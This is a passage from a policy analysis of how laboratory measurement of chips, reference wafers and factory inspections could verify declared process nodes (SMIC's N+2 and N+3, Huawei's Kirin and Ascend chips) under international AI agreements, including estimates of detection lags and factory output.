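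Hiding a chip's origin from the laboratory would be harder than hiding that of a swipe sample. The floorplan identifies the designer, and an experienced analyst would probably recognise N+3 from its pitches alone. But the agency could still send out unlabelled pieces of chips from SMIC, TSMC and Samsung as control samples, and the results would eventually expose a laboratory that tended to measure Chinese chips as finer than they were.

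When investigators buy a phone in a shop, the sealed record starts only at the purchase. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that companies document every transfer and storage of components along the AI chip supply chain. If this rule also covered phone chips, investigators could trace a processor back to a factory, but they would have to rely on paperwork from the companies under suspicion.

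Reference samples provide evidence that does not depend on the paperwork. When a state declares a production line, inspectors would take and store several wafers from it. A laboratory could later compare a suspect chip's pitches, materials, trench shapes and alignment marks with those of the stored wafers. Such comparisons will matter more if Hua Hong does make chips on processes licensed from SMIC. The inspectors would need new reference wafers whenever a factory changed its process.

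The collection should include chips from foreign foundries. Without TSMC chips for comparison, a laboratory could have mistaken the TSMC die in the Ascend 910B for a major advance by SMIC. Taiwan's factories would therefore have to take part, although most countries do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

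### Measuring the chips and judging a mismatch

At least two laboratories should measure each chip, and the state under test would have to accept them. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis would be poor choices because both are North American and China has blacklisted one of them. The IAEA sends its swipe samples to 18 accredited laboratories, including some in Russia and the United States, as well as its own. Its wider network, which also analyses nuclear material and supplies reference materials, has 26 laboratories in 14 countries, according to *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a page by SRNL, one of the American members. A chip network could include laboratories in China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Europe and the United States, which all have engineers who do this kind of microscopy.

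The laboratories would need instructions on where to cut the chip, because Ahmad and Wagner found that a block of memory or a patch of sparse wiring can mislead an analyst. Two laboratories that cut different parts of a chip could disagree even if both measured perfectly.

No measurement will match the declaration exactly, so the agreement needs a rule for how large a difference to tolerate. *Analysis of Historical Delta Values for IAEA/LANL NDA Training Courses* (Bonner, Geist and colleagues, 2009) describes the rule that IAEA inspectors learn at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They accept a declared value if it differs from their measurement by no more than three times the average difference between declared and measured values in earlier measurements of similar material with the same technique. For one type of uranium detector, the average difference was about 3.5 percent, so the inspectors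 tolerated differences of up to 10.5 percent.

Applied to a chip, the rule accepts a declared dimension D if the measured value M satisfies

|M − D| / D ≤ 3h

where h is the average relative difference in the past. With a declared gate pitch of 57 nm and an h of 1 percent, the laboratory would accept anything from 55.3 to 58.7 nm. It would almost always reject a chip whose gate pitch was really 54 nm. If h were 2 percent, the range would be 53.6 to 60.4 nm, and the same chip would probably pass. Cell height is a much better test here, because 198 nm is 13 percent less than the declared 228 nm and fails under either margin.

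Bonner and colleagues consider a margin that is too wide worse than one that is too narrow. Inspectors using too narrow a margin wrongly reject some honest declarations, but they can measure those items again. They have no reason to re-examine false declarations that they accepted because the margin was too wide. The argument applies to chips as long as a rejection leads to another measurement and not directly to an accusation. A laboratory that takes many measurements will get some false rejections. With a margin of three standard deviations and normally distributed errors, an honest value falls outside about once in 370 measurements, so a laboratory that measured eight dimensions on each of 50 chips would expect about one false rejection.

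Repeating a measurement helps only with random errors. If a microscope's magnification is 1 percent off, every pitch will be wrong by 1 percent, however many gates the analyst counts. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the two kinds of error separately. For one way of measuring the uranium in research-reactor fuel plates, the random error is 6 percent and the systematic error is 3 percent. The total for one measurement is √(6² + 3²), or 6.7 percent. If the random errors are independent and the systematic error stays the same, the average of n measurements has an error of

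u = √(6²/n + 3²)

which falls to 3.6 percent for nine measurements but never below 3 percent. A second laboratory with a different microscope, calibrated separately, can expose a systematic error that the first would never notice.

The IAEA bases its target values on more than 30 years of paired measurements by inspectors and plant operators, and has outside experts review the values. Chips have no public equivalent, since foundries seldom publish their pitches and TechInsights sells its measurements. The density figure that Huawei published in 2026 for its phone processors and the density implied by Ahmad and Wagner's dimensions form one such pair, and they agree to within 1 percent. An agency could collect more pairs before any agreement took effect by asking willing foundries for chips of known dimensions and sending them to every laboratory in the network.

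### Why compliant chips cannot prove a ceiling

A single chip with finer features than the declared limit is enough to refute the declaration, provided that the difference exceeds the measurement error and that a factory in the declaring country made the chip. The second condition could be harder to establish, because the government would probably say that the chip came from abroad. The Kirin 9006C and the Ascends show that this can be true of a Huawei product. The laboratory could test the claim's plausibility by comparing the chip with the reference samples. If the chip matched neither a foreign process nor a declared one, that would be evidence of an undeclared production line, though not necessarily of its location.

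No number of compliant chips can prove that no finer process exists. If 300 chips chosen at random from a population all comply, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of that population breaks the ceiling. In a population of 100 million, that could still mean almost a million violations. The result also applies only to the population the laboratory sampled. Buying phones from shops will not yield chips made for military computers or government data centres, and a process still in development may not have produced any finished chips. The Kirin X90 would have complied with an N+2 ceiling in June 2025, less than six months before TechInsights found N+3.

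Nuclear inspectors distinguish between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. Wagman says in *Life cycle of a sample* that the IAEA uses swipes to check both. Swipes can test completeness because nuclear work leaves traces that are very hard to remove. The technique dates from the 1990s, when inspectors in Iraq could not take ordinary samples from a bombed nuclear facility, so they wiped the wreckage with cotton towels. They found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. The IAEA's instruments can now detect less than a trillionth of a gram.

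Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, and there does not seem to be one for process nodes either. Dust from a chip factory would not reveal the gate pitch. The chips themselves would, but a factory can keep its chips indoors, whereas it is very hard to keep every particle of uranium off the walls.

According to Baker, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But those safeguards repeatedly failed to find undeclared facilities, because their designers had concentrated on declared ones. The agency investigated undeclared facilities in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria, and in the last three cases it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. A chip agreement that only sampled products from declared production lines could miss undeclared lines in the same way.

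### Tools, yield and serial numbers

Even with more samples, a laboratory could not test a declaration that a factory has no EUV machines or uses only Chinese equipment, because chip analysis does not identify tools, as Abt pointed out in 2022. Traces of quadruple patterning, such as the alternating line widths in N+3, suggest that SMIC used DUV for the layer where they appear, but they do not show what other equipment the factory has.

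A few samples also reveal almost nothing about yield or volume, but serial numbers might help. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If a factory numbers its products in sequence from 1, and the highest number in a random sample of k items is m, a good estimate of the total is

N = m + m/k − 1

If the highest number on 20 chips were 9.5 million, the estimate would be about 10 million chips.

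This works only if the manufacturer numbers its chips in order and does not expect anyone to look. The misleading number 2035 on the Kirin 9000S shows that the printing on a package can be unreliable. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are "not adversarially robust". They would make it difficult to pass one chip off as another by giving each chip a secret cryptographic key or using a physical quirk of its silicon that is hard to copy. But the factory would still decide which chips to register, so the total would be no more reliable unless inspectors watched the registration.

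Lot codes could be more useful than serial numbers because they could help to estimate yield. Factories move wafers in batches called lots, usually of 25, and some chips carry a record of their lot. To make 100 million Kirin-sized chips over 37.5 months with 600 on each wafer, as in the earlier calculation, SMIC would have needed about 8,900 wafers (356 lots) a month at a yield of 50 percent, or 44,000 wafers (1,760 lots) a month at 10 percent. A laboratory that read the codes on 200 chips from one month's production could compare 19,900 pairs of chips. If the chips came at random from all the lots, it would expect about 56 pairs with the same code at the higher yield (19,900 / 356) and about 11 at the lower one. With a reliable sales figure, the laboratory could use this count to distinguish a good yield from a very poor one without access to the factory.

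Phones from one shop may contain chips from only a few lots, which would produce too many matches and make the yield look too high. The visible code may also refer to the batch in which another company packaged the chips. A factory that wanted to hide wafers could put the same code on several lots. Lot codes would probably be most useful before a factory had reason to falsify them, or as a check on records that inspectors had already seen.

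The draft treaty would provide a partial count by requiring states to register the type, number and location of all AI chips in clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, along with serial numbers where available. States would update the register at least every 90 days. It would help count Ascends but not Kirins. SMIC makes both with the same processes, so nobody could calculate its 7 nm output from the register.

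### What verification proposals say about chip factories

The proposals that discuss chip factories in most detail come from research on AI treaties. Their main purpose is to establish how many AI chips exist and where they are, so the process node is secondary. None of the four discussed here includes laboratory measurement of the process among its measures for chip factories.

Baker describes several overlapping checks. To catch a factory that under-reports its output, inspectors would attach instruments to the machines or their power supply, track purchases of materials and monitor what leaves the site. They would search declared factories for undeclared machines and compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms. To find undeclared factories, governments would use satellites, suppliers' sales records and short-notice inspections. Baker presents these checks to show that methods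 from nuclear arms control could work, not to recommend them.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors work out what a factory could produce from its equipment. An EUV machine would be strong evidence that the factory could make the most advanced chips. The floor area or the number of lithography machines would set an upper limit on its output. For example, a DUV scanner that exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time can do 144,000 exposures in a 30-day month. If each wafer needs 34 exposures, the number ASML gave for a 7 nm chip made with DUV, one scanner can handle about 4,200 wafers a month, and ten can handle about 42,000.

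Laboratory analysis would make this limit more accurate, because TechInsights has shown that it can reconstruct the masks and patterning steps from a finished chip. Calculating capacity requires both the number of exposures per wafer, which the laboratory would supply, and the number of scanners, which the inspectors would supply.

Two of the proposals do have inspectors examine chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking at a sample, "potentially midway through production", to check that the chips contain any control mechanisms an agreement requires. Scher and Thiergart would compare a small number of randomly selected chips with the approved design, to rule out hidden changes that would defeat such mechanisms. This comparison is the closest any of the four proposals comes to chip forensics. It would check the circuit rather than the process, but the inspectors would already have the chip,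 the expertise and probably the microscope, so measuring the chip's pitches as well would add little work.

Scher and Thiergart also want inspectors to use cameras, stock audits and employee interviews to check that factories "have the manufacturing capacity claimed". They think such inspections could begin within a year, but they assume political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks.

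The draft treaty would monitor AI chips from fabrication until their installation in a data centre, and would stop production at any factory where monitoring was not feasible. It leaves the methods to an annex that does not yet exist. The proposal cites as a precedent the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which let inspectors at the gates of former missile factories weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. It acknowledges that chips are harder to inspect because their function is difficult to judge from outside. A box of N+2 wafers looks much like a box of N+3 wafers, so inspectors at the gate of a chip factory would have to take a few wafers from the shipments and send them to a laboratory.

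Chip forensics would be most useful for another part of the draft, which restricts research on "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips". Enforcing this restriction would require a record of each factory's process on the day the treaty took effect and a way to notice improvements. Dimensions and reference wafers would provide the record, and later samples could reveal a smaller pitch or memory cell. These samples would not reveal a better yield, which also lets a factory make more AI chips.

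Inspections would reveal much that laboratory analysis can't. Inspectors could see the tools, the experimental wafers and the production logs, which might show when risk production began and how many chips failed. But they could see these only in the factories they visited. Wasil and colleagues identify concealed manufacturing capability as the obvious way to evade factory inspections. A chip bought on the market could reveal a factory that inspectors didn't know about.

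### Trade secrets and managed access

Chipmakers would object that all this exposes their secrets. The objection is weak for products already on sale, because anyone can buy a Mate 80 and cut up its processor, and TechInsights sells a reconstruction of the process to its subscribers, who may well include SMIC's competitors. The objection is much stronger for factory visits, where inspectors could see machine settings, yields, customers' unreleased designs and processes still in development.

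The usual compromise in arms control is managed access, in which inspectors see enough to answer an agreed question while the host covers up the rest. Baker notes that inspectors have verified nuclear agreements without seeing much of the valuable research behind centrifuges, missiles and bombers, but is unsure whether this would be possible for AI. Scher and Thiergart would have a small group of experts from each country examine chip designs under strict information security.

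Measuring a process may be easier to reconcile with secrecy than examining a design. An inspector could cut a fragment out of a memory array, which would show the gate pitch, fin pitch and cell area but almost nothing about the product. Laboratories from both sides could measure it together in the host country, report only whether each dimension matched the declaration, and leave the images there under seal. However, outsiders would have to trust a list of passes and failures, whereas anyone with the phone and a good microscope can check what Ahmad and Wagner published.

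A country under export controls would also object to the declaration itself. From an accurate one, American officials would learn which building made the chips, which process it used and how many wafers it processed, and they could use this to target new restrictions. They have already restricted supplies to two Hua Hong plants on suspicion alone. SMIC has disclosed less since 2022, and China is unlikely to reverse that unless the same agreement limits how the United States can use the information.

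## How long detection takes and whether that is soon enough

Even accurate measurements would do little good if they came after a state had made the chips it wanted. SMIC's record gives some idea of how long outsiders take to confirm a new process, but it contains only a few cases, and the delay depends heavily on which event it is measured from.

### Lags from different starting events

| What outsiders confirmed | Starting event | Public confirmation | Lag |
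|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | SMIC's statement that it had entered risk production, 31 March 2021 | 20 July 2022 | Almost 16 months |
| N+1 | Start of production by MinerVa's account, July 2021 | 20 July 2022 | About 12 months |
| N+1 | MinerVa's web page, 22 September 2021 | 20 July 2022 | 10 months |
| N+2 | First sale of the Mate 60 Pro, 29 August 2023 | 4 September 2023 | 6 days |
| N+3 | Launch of the Mate 80, 25 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 16 days |
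| Stacked dies in the Kirin 9050 Pro | First sale of the Mate XT 2, 12 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 18 days |
| TSMC's dies in the Ascend 910B | First appearance in servers, 2022 | October 2024 | About two years |

Most of the difference between the 16-month lag for N+1 and the 6-day lag for N+2 comes from counting from different events, so the figures don't show that laboratories became that much faster. The lags can't be counted from the same event because SMIC told its shareholders that N+1 had reached risk production but never did the same for N+2, and the MinerVa miner, which used an N+1 chip, has no reliable date of first sale.

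The 18 days for the Kirin 9050 Pro are also less impressive than they look. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei announced the stacked design at the launch, so the photographs only confirmed what the company had already disclosed. The process nodes that IT之家 reported for the two dies were still unconfirmed in early October.

The lag also depends on how much confirmation a government wants. Sixteen days after the launch, TechInsights identified N+3. Its fuller analysis of the structure and materials followed on 13 March 2026, 108 days after the launch. Ahmad and Wagner published the second laboratory's measurements on 14 June, after 201 days. Under an agreement that required two laboratories to concur, confirming N+3 would have taken more than six months, although two laboratories working to a deadline would surely be quicker than two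 competitors choosing their own projects.

### When production of N+2 and N+3 began

A government would ideally measure the detection delay from the day SMIC began making chips on the new process, but SMIC has not published that date for N+2 or N+3. TechInsights noted in December 2025 that there was no official SMIC roadmap for such nodes. The chips don't reliably show the date either, since the apparent date code on the Kirin 9000S was wrong.

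Outsiders have to estimate when production began by working backwards from the date a phone went on sale. N+2 involves hundreds of manufacturing steps, and three months from bare wafer to packaged chip would be quick. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished AI processor. If a phone processor takes three to five months, SMIC must have started wafers for the first Mate 60 Pros by sometime between the end of March and the end of May 2023. For the first Mate 80s, the same calculation gives late June to late August 2025.

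Huawei's AI processors provide a rough check on N+3. Epoch AI believes that the Ascend 950's compute dies are made on N+3 and that one version, the 950PR, was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. If so, SMIC would have been processing those wafers by the end of 2025.

These are the latest plausible dates, and the true ones are probably earlier because Huawei needed working chips to test its phones before launching them. Gregory Allen of CSIS traced SMIC's work on N+2 back to at least early 2020.

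Counted from the first wafers for the phone, the lag was therefore at least three to five months for N+2 and about half a month longer for N+3. Going by MinerVa's date, it was 12 months for N+1. N+1 still took the longest to detect on this fairer comparison, probably because it was used in an obscure mining machine, whereas buyers were taking the Mate 60 Pro apart on camera within days.

### Which stages take the time

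| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| Development | At least three years for N+2 |
| Wafer processing and packaging | Probably three to five months |
| Storage | Unknown for the Kirin 9000S; more than three years for the Kirin 9006C |
| From first sale to the laboratory | Less than a week for the Mate 60 Pro; possibly two years for the Ascend 910B |
| Analysis | 24 hours to identify N+2; months to describe N+3 fully |
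| From analysis to publication | Almost none for the Mate 60 Pro; more than five weeks for the Ascend 910C |
| Acceptance by officials | About two weeks for the Mate 60 Pro; more than a year for the MinerVa chip |

For phones, laboratory analysis accounts for very little of the delay, so better microscopes would hardly have brought the Mate 60 Pro or Mate 80 discoveries forward. If SMIC started its wafers three to five months before the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, the six days between sale and publication were 4 to 6 percent of the total. With the same lead time for the Mate 80, the 16 days between sale and publication were 9 to 15 percent.

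SMIC and Huawei controlled every stage before the sale, and storage is the stage whose length can vary most. A phone company normally wants to sell a new processor quickly because the chip loses value every month, but Huawei kept the Kirin 9006C for more than three years and stockpiled Ascend dies made by TSMC until it could package them. A state that wanted to hide a manufacturing process could deliberately hold chips back in the same way.

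Even after a finding is public, officials can take a long time to accept it. When Senator Warner spoke in September 2023 of an industry perception that China had not reached 7 nm, the MinerVa finding had been public for nearly 14 months. But Commerce Secretary Raimondo testified only 15 days after Bloomberg's report on the Mate 60 Pro and did not dispute that SMIC had made the phone's processor. Whether SMIC could make the chips at scale was a separate question, and in March 2024 the Commerce Department still saw no evidence that it could.

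### Chips that never reach a laboratory

The first table lists lags only for chips that somebody sold and a laboratory obtained. It leaves out processes that have produced no such chip, and their lags are longer, perhaps endless. Averaging the known lags would therefore underestimate how long detection takes.

Suppose SMIC starts two new processes on the same day. Chips from the first go into a phone, and a laboratory identifies the process after 4 months. Chips from the second go into a military computing centre, and outsiders learn of them after 36 months. The true average lag is 20 months, but from month 4 to month 36, anyone compiling a table would know only of the first process and record a lag of 4 months.

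Outsiders could easily have missed N+1 too. The first customer they identified, MinerVa, happened to sell mining machines, and TechInsights bought the chip on the open market. If MinerVa had kept its machines to mine bitcoin, the Kirin 9000S might have been the first physical proof that SMIC could make 7 nm chips. That proof would have come 29 months after SMIC's statement about risk production, rather than 16.

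Laboratories also choose which products to open. Bloomberg paid for the Mate 60 Pro teardown when rumours about the phone were already widespread, but a new process used in an obscure networking chip might go unexamined for a long time. Huawei also wanted to sell its phones and had no agreement to break. A state violating a declaration would have a strong reason to keep the chips off the market, so the lags of 6 and 16 days are closer to a best case than to a forecast.

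### A lithography machine that has made no chips

Some advances leave no chip to examine. In December 2025, Potkin's Reuters article *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project said the team had completed the machine in early 2025. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered ASML's machines, and the project salvaged parts from older ASML equipment.

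The public learned of the machine roughly ten months after its completion, and six years into the government's wider drive for self-sufficiency in chips. The information came from people who talked even though recruits were given identity cards in false names and Huawei, which coordinates much of the work, kept its teams apart. Some evidence was already public. A Shanghai team led by ASML's former head of light-source technology had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a state optics institute was advertising "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. This evidence showed what China was attempting, but it could not have established that a machine worked.

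Laboratory analysis would become useful much later. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The first chips would presumably be test pieces that never leave the building. Even if a chip went on sale, an analyst would have to infer the use of an EUV machine from features too fine for DUV, or from the absence of the alternating line widths that spacers tend to leave.

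The 2026 reports give no sign that the prototype has made a chip. In July, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin, 2026) reported that it "remains years from production". In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described a prototype that had made no chips. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists on 29 September that China was developing EUV equipment but relied on DUV for now, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026).

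In October Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, publicly showed an EUV light source that it said contained 90 percent Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away. The source produces 15 watts, 6 percent of the 250 watts that ASML was working towards a decade earlier. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought the announcements might be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions were pointless.

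ASML's experience supports the sceptics, since the company took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercially available chips. But China knows that the technology works and has hired people who helped build it. Outside experts also base their judgments mainly on what China has chosen to show. When ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV, the Shenzhen prototype was already running, according to Reuters. Nobody relying on that forecast would have guessed that the prototype existed, though the forecast may still prove correct because a prototype is very far from a production machine.

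China's progress with DUV machines is just as hard to detect by examining a chip. Potkin's source said in July 2026 that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company without a website, had begun mass-producing immersion DUV scanners. It planned to build about 5 in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas James puts ASML's output at 130 a year. The same source said the Chinese scanners were still far from matching ASML's. If they were as fast, each could support about 4,200 wafers a month at 7 nm, and the 25 planned could support more than 100,000.

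### What would count as "in time"

The IAEA sets time goals for detecting the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match *conversion time*, which is how long the state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency defines these terms in its safeguards glossary (2022). It has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion within one month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if that material is in irradiated fuel, and one year for material such as low-enriched uranium that needs further enrichment or irradiation.

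The rule is deliberately based on the worst case, in which the state has already built every secret facility it needs, tested the processes with substitute materials, and prepared the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. However, the agency may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities.

For chips, the nearest equivalent of a significant quantity is a stock large enough to matter. Nobody has agreed on a number. Epoch AI says that training a frontier AI model requires tens of thousands of AI chips, so 100,000 processors is a reasonable round figure for an example. If a factory makes r good dies a month and the stock requires S of them, detection is in time only if

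detection time + response time < S / r

with detection time counted from the moment the first good dies leave the factory. Following the IAEA, a cautious inspector would assume that the packaging lines, memory chips and data centres were waiting for them.

Responding to a discovery also takes time. After the Mate 60 Pro appeared, the Commerce Department did not write to the suppliers of SMIC's most advanced factory until late 2023. The letters could only affect future deliveries, not chips that already existed.

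### How much a factory makes before anyone knows

Take a factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month into dies of 665 square millimetres, the size in the Ascend 910C. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer divides its area by the area of a die and subtracts an allowance for the edge:

n = π × 150² / 665 − π × 300 / √(2 × 665) ≈ 106 − 26 = 80

If 30 percent of the dies work, the factory makes

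10,000 × 80 × 0.30 = 240,000 good dies a month.

Each 910C needs two dies. If three quarters of the processors work after packaging, as industry sources told CSIS, output is 90,000 processors a month. This scale is realistic, since Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 averages 125,000 a month.

With a detection lag of two weeks, the factory would have made about 110,000 good dies, enough for 41,000 processors. With a lag of twelve months, it would have made 2.88 million dies, enough for more than a million processors. Huawei obtained almost exactly that many dies from TSMC through front companies before TechInsights opened the 910B. A loss of this size has already happened, although in that case it was TSMC that did not know where its chips were going.

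The factory would need 34 days to make the dies for 100,000 processors. Detection within two weeks of the start of production would be soon enough, leaving almost three weeks to respond. But the laboratories' lags of 6 and 16 days start when a phone goes on sale, and SMIC has to finish the chips well before that. If good dies start leaving the factory two months before the launch and the laboratory needs two weeks after it, the factory will have made about 600,000 of them by the time the laboratory finishes. By this standard, even the fast teardown of the Mate 60 Pro would have come too late.

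The inputs are uncertain. Published estimates differ by more than the calculation can comfortably absorb:

- Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mostly for Ascends, and to reach a yield of 30 percent by the end of the year. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took this from a snippet of the bank's report that a social media user had shared.
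- Bloomberg put the yield at about 20 percent for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.
- SemiAnalysis thought Huawei would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month for its Ascends.
- CSIS's sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* combined this with a yield of 20 percent.
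- Nikkei's sources said in February 2026 that China was making fewer than 20,000 relatively advanced wafers and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, as TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports. The figures are presumably monthly.
- heise expects Hua Hong to process several thousand wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2026.

The table assumes 80 dies per wafer. It uses a 30 percent yield where an estimate doesn't include one, and it uses 10,000 wafers for Cambricon's yield.

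| Case | Wafers per month | Yield | Good dies in two weeks | Good dies in twelve months | Days to 100,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small new line, as at Hua Hong | 3,000 | 30% | 33,000 | 0.9 million | 113 |
| Cambricon's yield | 10,000 | 20% | 74,000 | 1.9 million | 51 |
| Morgan Stanley's estimate | 7,000 | 30% | 77,000 | 2.0 million | 48 |
| Worked example | 10,000 | 30% | 110,000 | 2.9 million | 34 |
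| SemiAnalysis' upper limit for Ascends | 20,000 | 30% | 220,000 | 5.8 million | 17 |
| SMIC's reported target, all for AI | 50,000 | 20% | 370,000 | 9.6 million | 10 |
| China's reported target, all for AI | 100,000 | 30% | 1.1 million | 29 million | 3 |

A lag of twelve months is too long in every case. Detection two weeks after the first good dies would be soon enough for the smaller factories, but would leave only three days to respond at 20,000 wafers a month and would come too late at 50,000. The cases with the largest output are unrealistic because SMIC also has to make phone chips, but they show that a detection system that works today could become too slow if China builds more capacity.

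Outside estimates of China's current capacity for advanced chips disagree. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, more than twice what Nikkei's sources reported for the whole country two months later, though the two may define an advanced wafer differently. This disagreement matters more for setting a detection deadline than a few days of laboratory time.

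Die size also affects output. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and by the same approximation, 143 such dies fit on a wafer. The defect density that gives a 30 percent yield for the larger dies gives about 48 percent for these. The factory would make nearly 700,000 good dies a month, almost three times as many as with the larger dies, although each would contain less circuitry. N+3 may not achieve such yields yet. TechInsights expected low yields on large dies and thought the process would not be viable for data-centre chips (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026), whereas Epoch AI believes Huawei is already using it for them.

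A memory shortage could give inspectors more time. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 Ascends in 2026, or 20,000 a month. If every hidden processor needed that memory, making 100,000 would take five months no matter how many dies SMIC made. However, Epoch AI also expects Huawei to ship 750,000 processors with slower memory that is easier to get, and a state could store its dies until HBM became available.

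The calculation so far assumes that the agreement bans the state from making these dies at all. Detection is less urgent if the agreement only limits which process the state may use. A state that could legally make AI dies on N+2 would gain about 22 percent more transistors per wafer by secretly moving to N+3 (113.4 / 93). In the worked example, this is equivalent to about 53,000 extra dies a month, so gaining the equivalent of 100,000 extra processors would take five months, or longer if the new process had a poor yield at first. A laboratory that buys phones could find N+3 within that time. Epoch AI expects the next process, N+4, to add about another 20 percent, so the same would apply to it.

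### Phones, data centres and factory samples

Laboratories found N+2 and N+3 in phones, which tend to get a new process early because their small dies yield better. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies made on the same process would. Huawei also plans to use its stacking technique in several generations of phones before it puts stacked logic in an Ascend in 2030.

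The phone market can thus give some warning of what will later appear in AI processors. The Mate 80 went on sale in November 2025, and Epoch AI places mass production of the 950PR in the following quarter. A state that wanted to avoid detection could keep making its phones on the old process. It would lose sales and learn more slowly, but a government that had decided to break an agreement might well accept both.

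Processors in state data centres are much harder to obtain. Even the location of most AI chips is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, cites Epoch AI's finding that the facilities it could identify housed 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. Most of these chips belong to companies that have no particular reason to hide them.

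If outsiders had a 5 percent chance each month of obtaining a processor from a closed data centre, perhaps through theft or careless resale, they would wait 20 months on average. The factory in the worked example would make 4.8 million good dies in that time. After a year, there would still be a 54 percent chance (0.95¹²) that the outsiders had nothing. The 5 percent is a guess, but the Ascend 910B suggests that it is not absurdly low. That processor was in servers as early as 2022, and Baidu ordered more than 1,000 in 2023, yet the public did not learn who had made its dies until October 2024.

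Samples from the factory would remove most of this wait. A chipmaker builds the fins and gates before adding the wiring, so a half-finished wafer already shows the fin pitch and the gate pitch. If inspectors came once a month and the laboratory needed a week, they would identify a new process within about 37 days of those features appearing on the first wafers. The complete process takes around three months, so they would usually know before the first finished chip left the factory, but they might not if they visited only every three months.

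Chipmaking is slow, which also makes it difficult to hide a process between monthly visits. Wafers that take three months to finish would still be in the factory when the inspectors returned, unless somebody moved them. A factory making 10,000 wafers a month would have about 30,000 unfinished ones. To be 95 percent sure of finding a process used on 1 percent of them, the inspectors would need to test about 300 chosen at random. Cutting up that many would cost around $3 million a visit at Allen's assumed $10,000 per wafer. Factories already check line widths during production with electron microscopes that leave the wafer intact, so the inspectors could check most of the sample this way and cut up only a few.

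None of this works at a factory that the inspectors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart suggest registering production facilities in key parts of the chip supply chain with a central verifier, but a state could leave one out. SemiAnalysis believed in 2025 that Huawei was building its own network of factories through shell companies. It noticed them partly because Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. A factory has to buy its machines before it can process a wafer, so equipment sales could give an earlier warning than any chip. Foreign suppliers' records will become less useful for this as Chinese companies such as Aishengna replace those suppliers.
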